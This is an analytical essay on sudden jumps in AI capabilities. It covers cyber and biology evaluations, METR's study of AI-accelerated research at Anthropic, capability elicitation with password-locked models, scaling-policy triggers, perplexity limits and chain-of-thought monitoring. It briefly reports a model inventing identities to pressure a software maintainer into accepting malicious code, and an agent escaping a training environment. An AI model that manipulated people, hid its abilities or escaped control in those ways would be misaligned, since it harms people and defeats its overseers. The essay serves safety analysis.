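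AISI considers it too early to tell whether progress has become permanently faster. Its trend line starts with the first reasoning models, so it can't show whether those models changed the slope.

The ranges are easier than many real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. In terms of the five-step example, AISI supplies the first step and removes any step that involves a defender. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access.

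### A stronger model or a stronger test?

An apparent jump can also be a late discovery. The old model may already have had the ability, but its testers used a poor prompt, too few tools or too little computation. Developers can detect this failure of elicitation by retesting the old model with the new method. Suppose an old model scored 20% with the old method, and a new model scores 60% with a better one. If the old model scores 45% with the better method, then 25 of the 40 points came from the change in method and 15 from the new model.

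AISI's range results pass this check fairly well. AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same budget of up to 100 million tokens, so the six-step lead is not just the result of a larger token budget. AISI also ran older models, including Sonnet 4.5, with budgets of that size.

The time horizons are different, because AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to make results comparable from year to year. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. With it, GPT-5.5 always completed all but one of the long tasks, and it completed that one reliably once AISI removed the limit. Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets than older ones do. A capped test can therefore show the pace of change reasonably well while badly understating what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could do.

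This also makes the two explanations harder to separate cleanly. If a model benefits from 100 million tokens only because its training taught it to stay on task for that long, the gain depends on both the model and the token budget. Running the older model with the larger budget shows how much the budget alone would have added.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Developers' own risk classifications changed soon after reasoning models arrived. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these classifications in system cards, which describe the tests a company ran before releasing a model.

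| Model | Date of release | Developer's classification for biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Low |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Medium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anthropic's level 2, with standard safeguards |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic's level 3, with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | "High" |

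OpenAI's rating rose with its first reasoning model, and within ten months both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached their stricter categories. The timing suggests that reasoning training contributed. But a scale with so few categories makes gradual improvement look like a jump. Both companies also assigned the stricter categories as a precaution. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Two models in neighbouring categories may therefore differ very little.

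The rise in dangerous capabilities looks smoother in test scores. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

Ordinary models had already passed the experts' average. According to *Time* magazine, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% and the October version scored 33.6%, a gain of about 1.7 points a month. Six months later, in April 2025, o3 scored about ten points higher, which is almost the same pace. Three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, but they show no sign that reasoning training made this ability jump. The publication of a test with a human comparison changed the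 public's view of this ability, but it came after models had passed the human score.

Answering questions is only part of the work, and trials with novices show how much the rest matters. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic asked people to write plans for a biological attack. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%.

In the laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. Between June and August 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks typical of virology work. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the models did better on four of the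 five tasks. The team estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The contrast fits the chain of steps. Models had greatly improved the text-based part of the work, and novices then failed at handling materials, which takes practice. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

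A trained biologist, like the specialist in the five-step example, already has the practical skill, so better written advice would raise the danger gradually, and a trial with novices would not show the increase. For novices, the danger would change suddenly only if something replaced practical skill, such as a model that watches the work and corrects it, or laboratory equipment that a model can operate. Either could matter more than another large gain on written tests.

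### METR's study of Anthropic

Automated AI research differs from other dangerous capabilities because its main effect is to make the others arrive sooner. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models.

METR found that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, and the main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One year therefore brought about 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, which put Anthropic less than a year ahead of its earlier trend. That lead is tiny by the measure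 used for the historical cases, but the change in pace matters because a doubled pace adds another year of lead every year.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions.

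The case that progress has sped up, rather than jumped once, rests largely on unreleased models that the public can't test. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the newer internal models rule out this reading because they continue along a steeper line.

Anthropic's programming record offers a better clue about components. *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself instead of suggesting code for people to copy, and rose faster from 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Letting a model run code is a run-time method,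 so the 2025 change of slope followed a new component, while the 2026 change followed a gradual improvement. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers had seen early signs of such contributions. People were still doing the steps AI was weak at, and the pace of research rose fairly gradually, as the five-step example suggests it would.

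Automating the last human step in a research project could affect its speed much more than its success. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours' worth of the work in one hour while people still need ten hours for the rest. The project now takes 11 hours, which is about nine times as fast. If AI then does the remaining work at the same speed, the project takes just over an hour, which is 90 times as fast as the original. A component that removes the last human step could therefore make research about ten times faster all at once, after years in which every improvement seemed modest.

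### What would slow research down next?

That calculation assumes that nothing except human work takes time. Much of the dispute about automated research concerns what else would limit it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that researchers must already have become far more productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the starting point is that capability grows with both training compute and better methods. If methods had grown at rate *s* and compute at rate *c*, and only the methods sped up, then doubling the total requires

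$$s_{\text{new}} = 2(s+c) - c = 2s + c$$

Progress in methods must have tripled if methods and compute had contributed equally, or risen 2.5-fold if methods had contributed twice as much as compute.

Research progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so doubling progress in methods takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the staff were guessing about their own work.

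Karthik Tadepalli accepts the general model but disputes how much credit AI deserves. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the formula

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

For progress to be 2.5 times as fast as before, labour would have to be 5.3 times as productive if research compute had stayed on its old path. If Anthropic had three times that much research compute, labour would have to be only 2.2 times as productive. Under his own assumptions, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

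This is consistent with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, since experiments use a separate part of a company's compute. The argument about incentives is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what Anthropic spent on experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this partway through.

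Another possible limit is that research is hard to divide among many workers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that a million automated researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's work and can combine their results. Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. If the ability to divide up work improves too slowly, automating research would speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

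Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress could be faster. It treats limited compute and months-long training runs as real obstacles, but predicts that more efficient methods will shorten both experiments and training runs. There is some support for this in past progress, as developers have repeatedly reached the same performance with less compute. But they usually used the saved compute to train bigger models instead of finishing sooner.

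METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. The finding is evidence against an imminent limit, but it is little evidence of what would happen once AI had taken over the human steps, when the number of automated researchers could grow far beyond anything METR observed. Trammell proposes testing growing teams of agents on a fixed research problem, which would show where additional copies stop helping.

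Some of these capabilities may already have reached the point where Anthropic's policy calls for action. One of its thresholds is met when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July 2026 models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even when capabilities rise gradually, a company may not notice when they cross a threshold.

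### When general progress is a good guide

General progress in software has been a fairly good guide to progress in cyberattack. AISI found a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and calculated 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks over the same period. The two kinds of task require many of the same skills, such as reading code, running commands and recovering from mistakes. In February 2026, a forecaster with only METR's data would have judged the pace of cyber progress about right.

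The same forecaster would have had less warning of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Including the model shortens METR's doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4, but the model went well beyond AISI's cyber trend. The forecast fails differently in biology, where models that beat experts on a written test gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. General progress predicts the steps that resemble the tests, but it can fail to predict other steps.

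Persuading or deceiving people is one of those steps. Bot Mutiny reports that during an AISI test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its cyber ranges have no active defenders and its shorter tasks are self-contained, so neither measures how well a model can manipulate a person who is blocking it.

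## What can be done before a missing component arrives?

A test of a finished system measures it with its weakest part in place, so the score may be a poor guide to what the same system could do a year later if that part improves. Developers can learn more by finding the part that limits performance on a dangerous task, supplying a working version themselves, and testing what the system can do with it.

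### Finding the weak part and standing in for it

The tester first lists the steps of the task and tests each one separately. Each test starts from a correct result of the previous step, so an early failure doesn't hide a later skill. If success requires every step, the one with the lowest success rate limits the task most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to map the likely attackers, routes and harms for each dangerous capability, along with "model capability bottlenecks". Rodriguez and colleagues did this for cyberattacks. Such a list may be incomplete because people write it, and an AI may find a route with different steps.

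In a stand-in test, a person does the weak step by hand. In the five-step example, the AI alone had a 0.5% chance of completing the project in year three and a 1.3% chance in year five. If a person had done the fifth step with 90% success, those chances would have been 22% and 59%. The AI reached 59% on its own in year six, after the component arrived.

Several groups have run tests that supply a missing component, though they didn't describe them that way. AISI starts the models it tests inside the target network, which gives them the first step of an attack. Other researchers gave models a written description of a visual puzzle instead of the picture, so the models didn't need vision to attempt it.

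Google DeepMind also measured how much help an agent needed. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested whether agents could acquire money and computers and copy themselves to new machines. When an agent got stuck, an expert chose the best of several actions the model proposed, and the team counted this help in bits. Choosing the best of eight proposals counts as three bits, so doing it at ten steps counts as 30. An agent choosing at random would make the same ten choices about once in a billion attempts. If a later model needed help at only two steps, the total would be six bits, and random choices would succeed about once in 64 attempts. Both models would probably score zero in ten unaided attempts, although the second is far closer to success.

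A human helper will find it hard to improve only one step. If the helper's advice also raised each of the other four steps from 70% to 80%, the year-three result would be 37% instead of 22%. Some components, such as continual learning, would also improve every step at once. The nearest stand-in for continual learning may be a person who writes the model's notes after each task. The method also works only for components that somebody has thought of, and nobody would have thought to stand in for GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

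### Eliciting strongly before calling a model safe

A low score is reassuring only if testers tried hard to get a high one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test models without their safety training, since refusals can hide an ability and an attacker might steal the model or jailbreak it. Testers also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. A thorough tester would remove the refusals, train the model briefly on the task, give it tools, and then allow more tokens and attempts until the score stops rising.

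Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested how well elicitation works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which ability to look for. Weaker methods can miss nearly all of an ability, as the URIAL prompt did with mathematics in a small Llama 2. Elicitation also can't show what a model would do with a component that nobody has built.

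### How large a margin would have to be

Version 2.2 required full new tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better methods as extra training compute, much like the compute-equivalent gain.

At 4.1-fold growth a year, training compute alone takes about a year to grow fourfold. If better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year and reaches fourfold in about seven months. In ordinary times, then, the two triggers would have come due at nearly the same moment. A single new component can skip more than one interval:

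| Gain from the component | Fourfold intervals crossed at once | Margin needed to cover it plus six months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.2 | 17-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 34-fold |
| 20-fold | 2.2 | 68-fold |

Davidson and colleagues found many cheap improvements in this range. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level, with new tests every three months. At 11.6-fold a year, ordinary progress would use up that buffer in about nine months. After a fivefold gain from a new component, it would use up the rest in less than a month.

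Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it dropped the sixfold figure because the science of testing could not support a precise buffer. It had lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent tests crowded out thorough ones. Large margins are also burdensome, since a 68-fold margin would require a company to treat a model as dangerous about 20 months before ordinary progress made it so.

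The fourfold rule had a more specific gap, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pre-training and accounted for post-training improvements only by elapsed time. A twentyfold gain from a new post-training method could therefore have gone up to six months without a full test. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach the danger level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A missing component may well be such an advance, so the policy openly left this case out.

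### From numbers to judgement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all started with numerical triggers and later replaced them:

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | July 2026: a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when a released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
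| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | April 2025: tests of new frontier models, of agents that substantially advance capability, and of updates with unexpectedly large gains |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | 2025: regular tests with an alert level below the danger level, and tests of models with exceptional gains |

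Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. The newer rules suit missing components better in one respect, because staff can respond to a new tool or memory system that would not show up in any compute figure. But staff have to recognise a large gain before they test for it. OpenAI's early draft was the only one of the three to name an algorithmic breakthrough as a trigger in itself.

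The companies also differ in what they do once a model reaches a danger level. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its "High" level, and also during development at its "Critical" level. Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert level. Anthropic once had the firmest rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable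 safeguards.

The only number left in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the usual rate of progress. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. A component that multiplied effective compute by five would raise an ordinary year's growth to 45-fold, and one that multiplied it by twenty would raise it to 180-fold. However, Anthropic counts the doubling only if automation plausibly caused much of it, so a component that people invented could push growth past 81-fold without crossing the threshold. That makes sense for a rule about AI speeding up its own development, but it leaves sudden gains from other causes to the company's judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

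### Why limits on training compute can miss a new component

Several laws also set thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

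DeepSeek-R1 shows what such a line can miss. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

or a third of the European line. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning then used only about 4% as many GPU hours as the base model's training, yet it produced the large gain on the AIME. California counts later training toward its total, but an extra 4% hardly changes it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line on the strength of its abilities, though only after someone has noticed them.

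*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on improving AI, including experiments. The limit would cover the research that produces new components as well as the final training run. But the proposal treats activities that need little compute as negligible. That assumption is risky, because step-by-step prompting needed no training at all. The assumption is safer for components that researchers can find only through many large experiments.

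### The proposal to limit perplexity

Comparing models by how well they predict text before post-training would catch some of what compute misses. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should make this comparison. He published OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which is the same thing as loss, on code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest model's to a choice among about 2.1.

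Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took this up on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

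There may not be much time to settle those questions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The change could be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

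Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his comparisons, which use Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Loss before post-training | Capability index |
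|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. The measure would also have missed the arrival of reasoning training and human feedback, and it would have shown longer context as only a small improvement. It would have detected the Transformer best of the historical components.

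Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he called possibly "a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. He would track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and have outside evaluators work inside the labs.

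Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 and the one that splits it into 1,400 scores 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this difference, but each lab also tests on its own private code.

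Kaplan's evidence is a convincing argument against using loss as the only limit, but a much weaker one against Pachocki's wording, which allows for other measurements. Loss shows early when designs and data improve, and tests of finished models can catch gains from post-training.

### Safety methods that depend on an absence

Some safety methods work only because a component is missing. For example, a developer can test a model once, before release, because its parameters don't change afterward. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of tests within about a month. A model that learned from its work every day would change about 30 times in that period. If 1,000 customers each had their own copy, there would soon be 1,000 different models to test.

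If a model keeps learning after deployment, developers could freeze it between rounds of testing, though they would lose some of the benefit of that learning. They could also store what it learns in a separate, removable set of parameters, and run a short set of dangerous-capability tests after every update. Models that save notes already make it slightly less safe to assume that a tested model will keep behaving the same way, since a bad note can change how even a frozen model behaves.

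The other missing component is reasoning without words. Current models do most of their long reasoning in text, so people and monitoring programs can check it for signs of deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this opportunity fragile and advises developers to track how well monitoring works and to weigh it when choosing new designs. Developers may be tempted to give it up because a model's internal representations can hold more information than text. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas DeepSeek-V3 represents each token internally with 7,168 numbers, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. Most of those bits may be useless for reasoning, so the real advantage could be far smaller.

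Pachocki says labs should reach a milestone before crossing the first limit, such as developing a successor to this kind of monitoring. The deadline for the new method would then depend on when the old one is expected to decline. A similar rule could apply to safety arguments in general. In version 3.4, Anthropic accepts that an early argument against sabotage by AI may "rely heavily on capability limitations". If the company listed the components whose absence it was relying on, the arrival of any of them would be a clear reason to reopen the argument.

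### How long the warning lasts

When one company releases a system with a new component, others have some time to prepare before anyone can download something similar and remove its safeguards. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December. DeepSeek published R1, with its weights and method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and about six weeks after the full o1.

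Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack. This means that open-weight models in mid-October could do roughly what the best closed models could do between mid-March and mid-April, when Claude Mythos Preview was announced. The two estimates measure different things, because this one is a lag in overall ability, which depends on much more than one component, but both suggest planning for months rather than years.

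Testing uses up part of that time. If evaluators need a month to measure a new system, a four-month lead leaves three months to patch software or strengthen screening. Work inside the company before release could lengthen the warning, but only if the company tells somebody. A stand-in test lengthens it further, because defenders can start before anyone has the component.

### Does naming a missing component help people build it?

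A stand-in test measures how valuable a component would be, and a rival developer could use the result as a reason to invest in it. This worry is reasonable, because Hochreiter's 1991 diagnosis motivated the work that produced the LSTM. R1 also followed o1 quickly, which suggests that knowing an approach works may be a large part of what a competitor needs, although DeepSeek may already have been working on it.

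The risk of publishing depends on what the publication adds. Every leading lab already knows that models lack continual learning, so repeating it doesn't speed anyone up. A measurement showing that a particular form of memory would make an agent 40 times as likely to complete an attack is more sensitive, and a working method is more sensitive still.

Anthropic and OpenAI recently resolved this conflict differently. Anthropic redacted METR's study of its research to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR. The redactions may have slowed rivals, but they also reduced outside checking. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors see where it stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

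Outside review offers a compromise between publishing results and keeping them private. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must show a nearly unredacted risk report to at least one outside reviewer when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the redactions were justified. Results of stand-in tests could go through the same process, so that reviewers see the details and the public learns how large the danger is. When a component is already widely recognized as missing, the case for publishing is strong, because defenders gain time and competitors learn little.

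### Christiano's call to pause algorithmic progress

Paul Christiano called for a much stronger measure in his November 2026 interview with Patel. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as a call for developers to pause progress in the algorithms of leading AI systems until security and alignment are ready. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of losing control in that year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions.

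His argument for stopping early depends partly on how methods spread. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, the system or the techniques behind it could well leak or be stolen. Slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would therefore have serious drawbacks, and current risk assessments might not reveal the danger in time.

A pause on algorithms has an advantage over a limit on compute or perplexity because it covers components that nobody has named yet. But it would be very hard to verify. A company can count the chips in a training run, but the idea behind a new component may fit in a few lines of code. Limits on compute for experiments would help, especially once AI systems do most of the research and need a lot of compute to do it. Short pauses are at least possible. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a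 time in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

A pause on algorithms alone could also build up an overhang. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would grow about 17-fold over a two-year pause. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute to the power 0.39, so a component that behaved the same way would bring about three times as large a gain after the pause as before. Christiano's plan would therefore be safer if it also limited training compute, unless security and alignment improved enough during the pause to handle the larger step.
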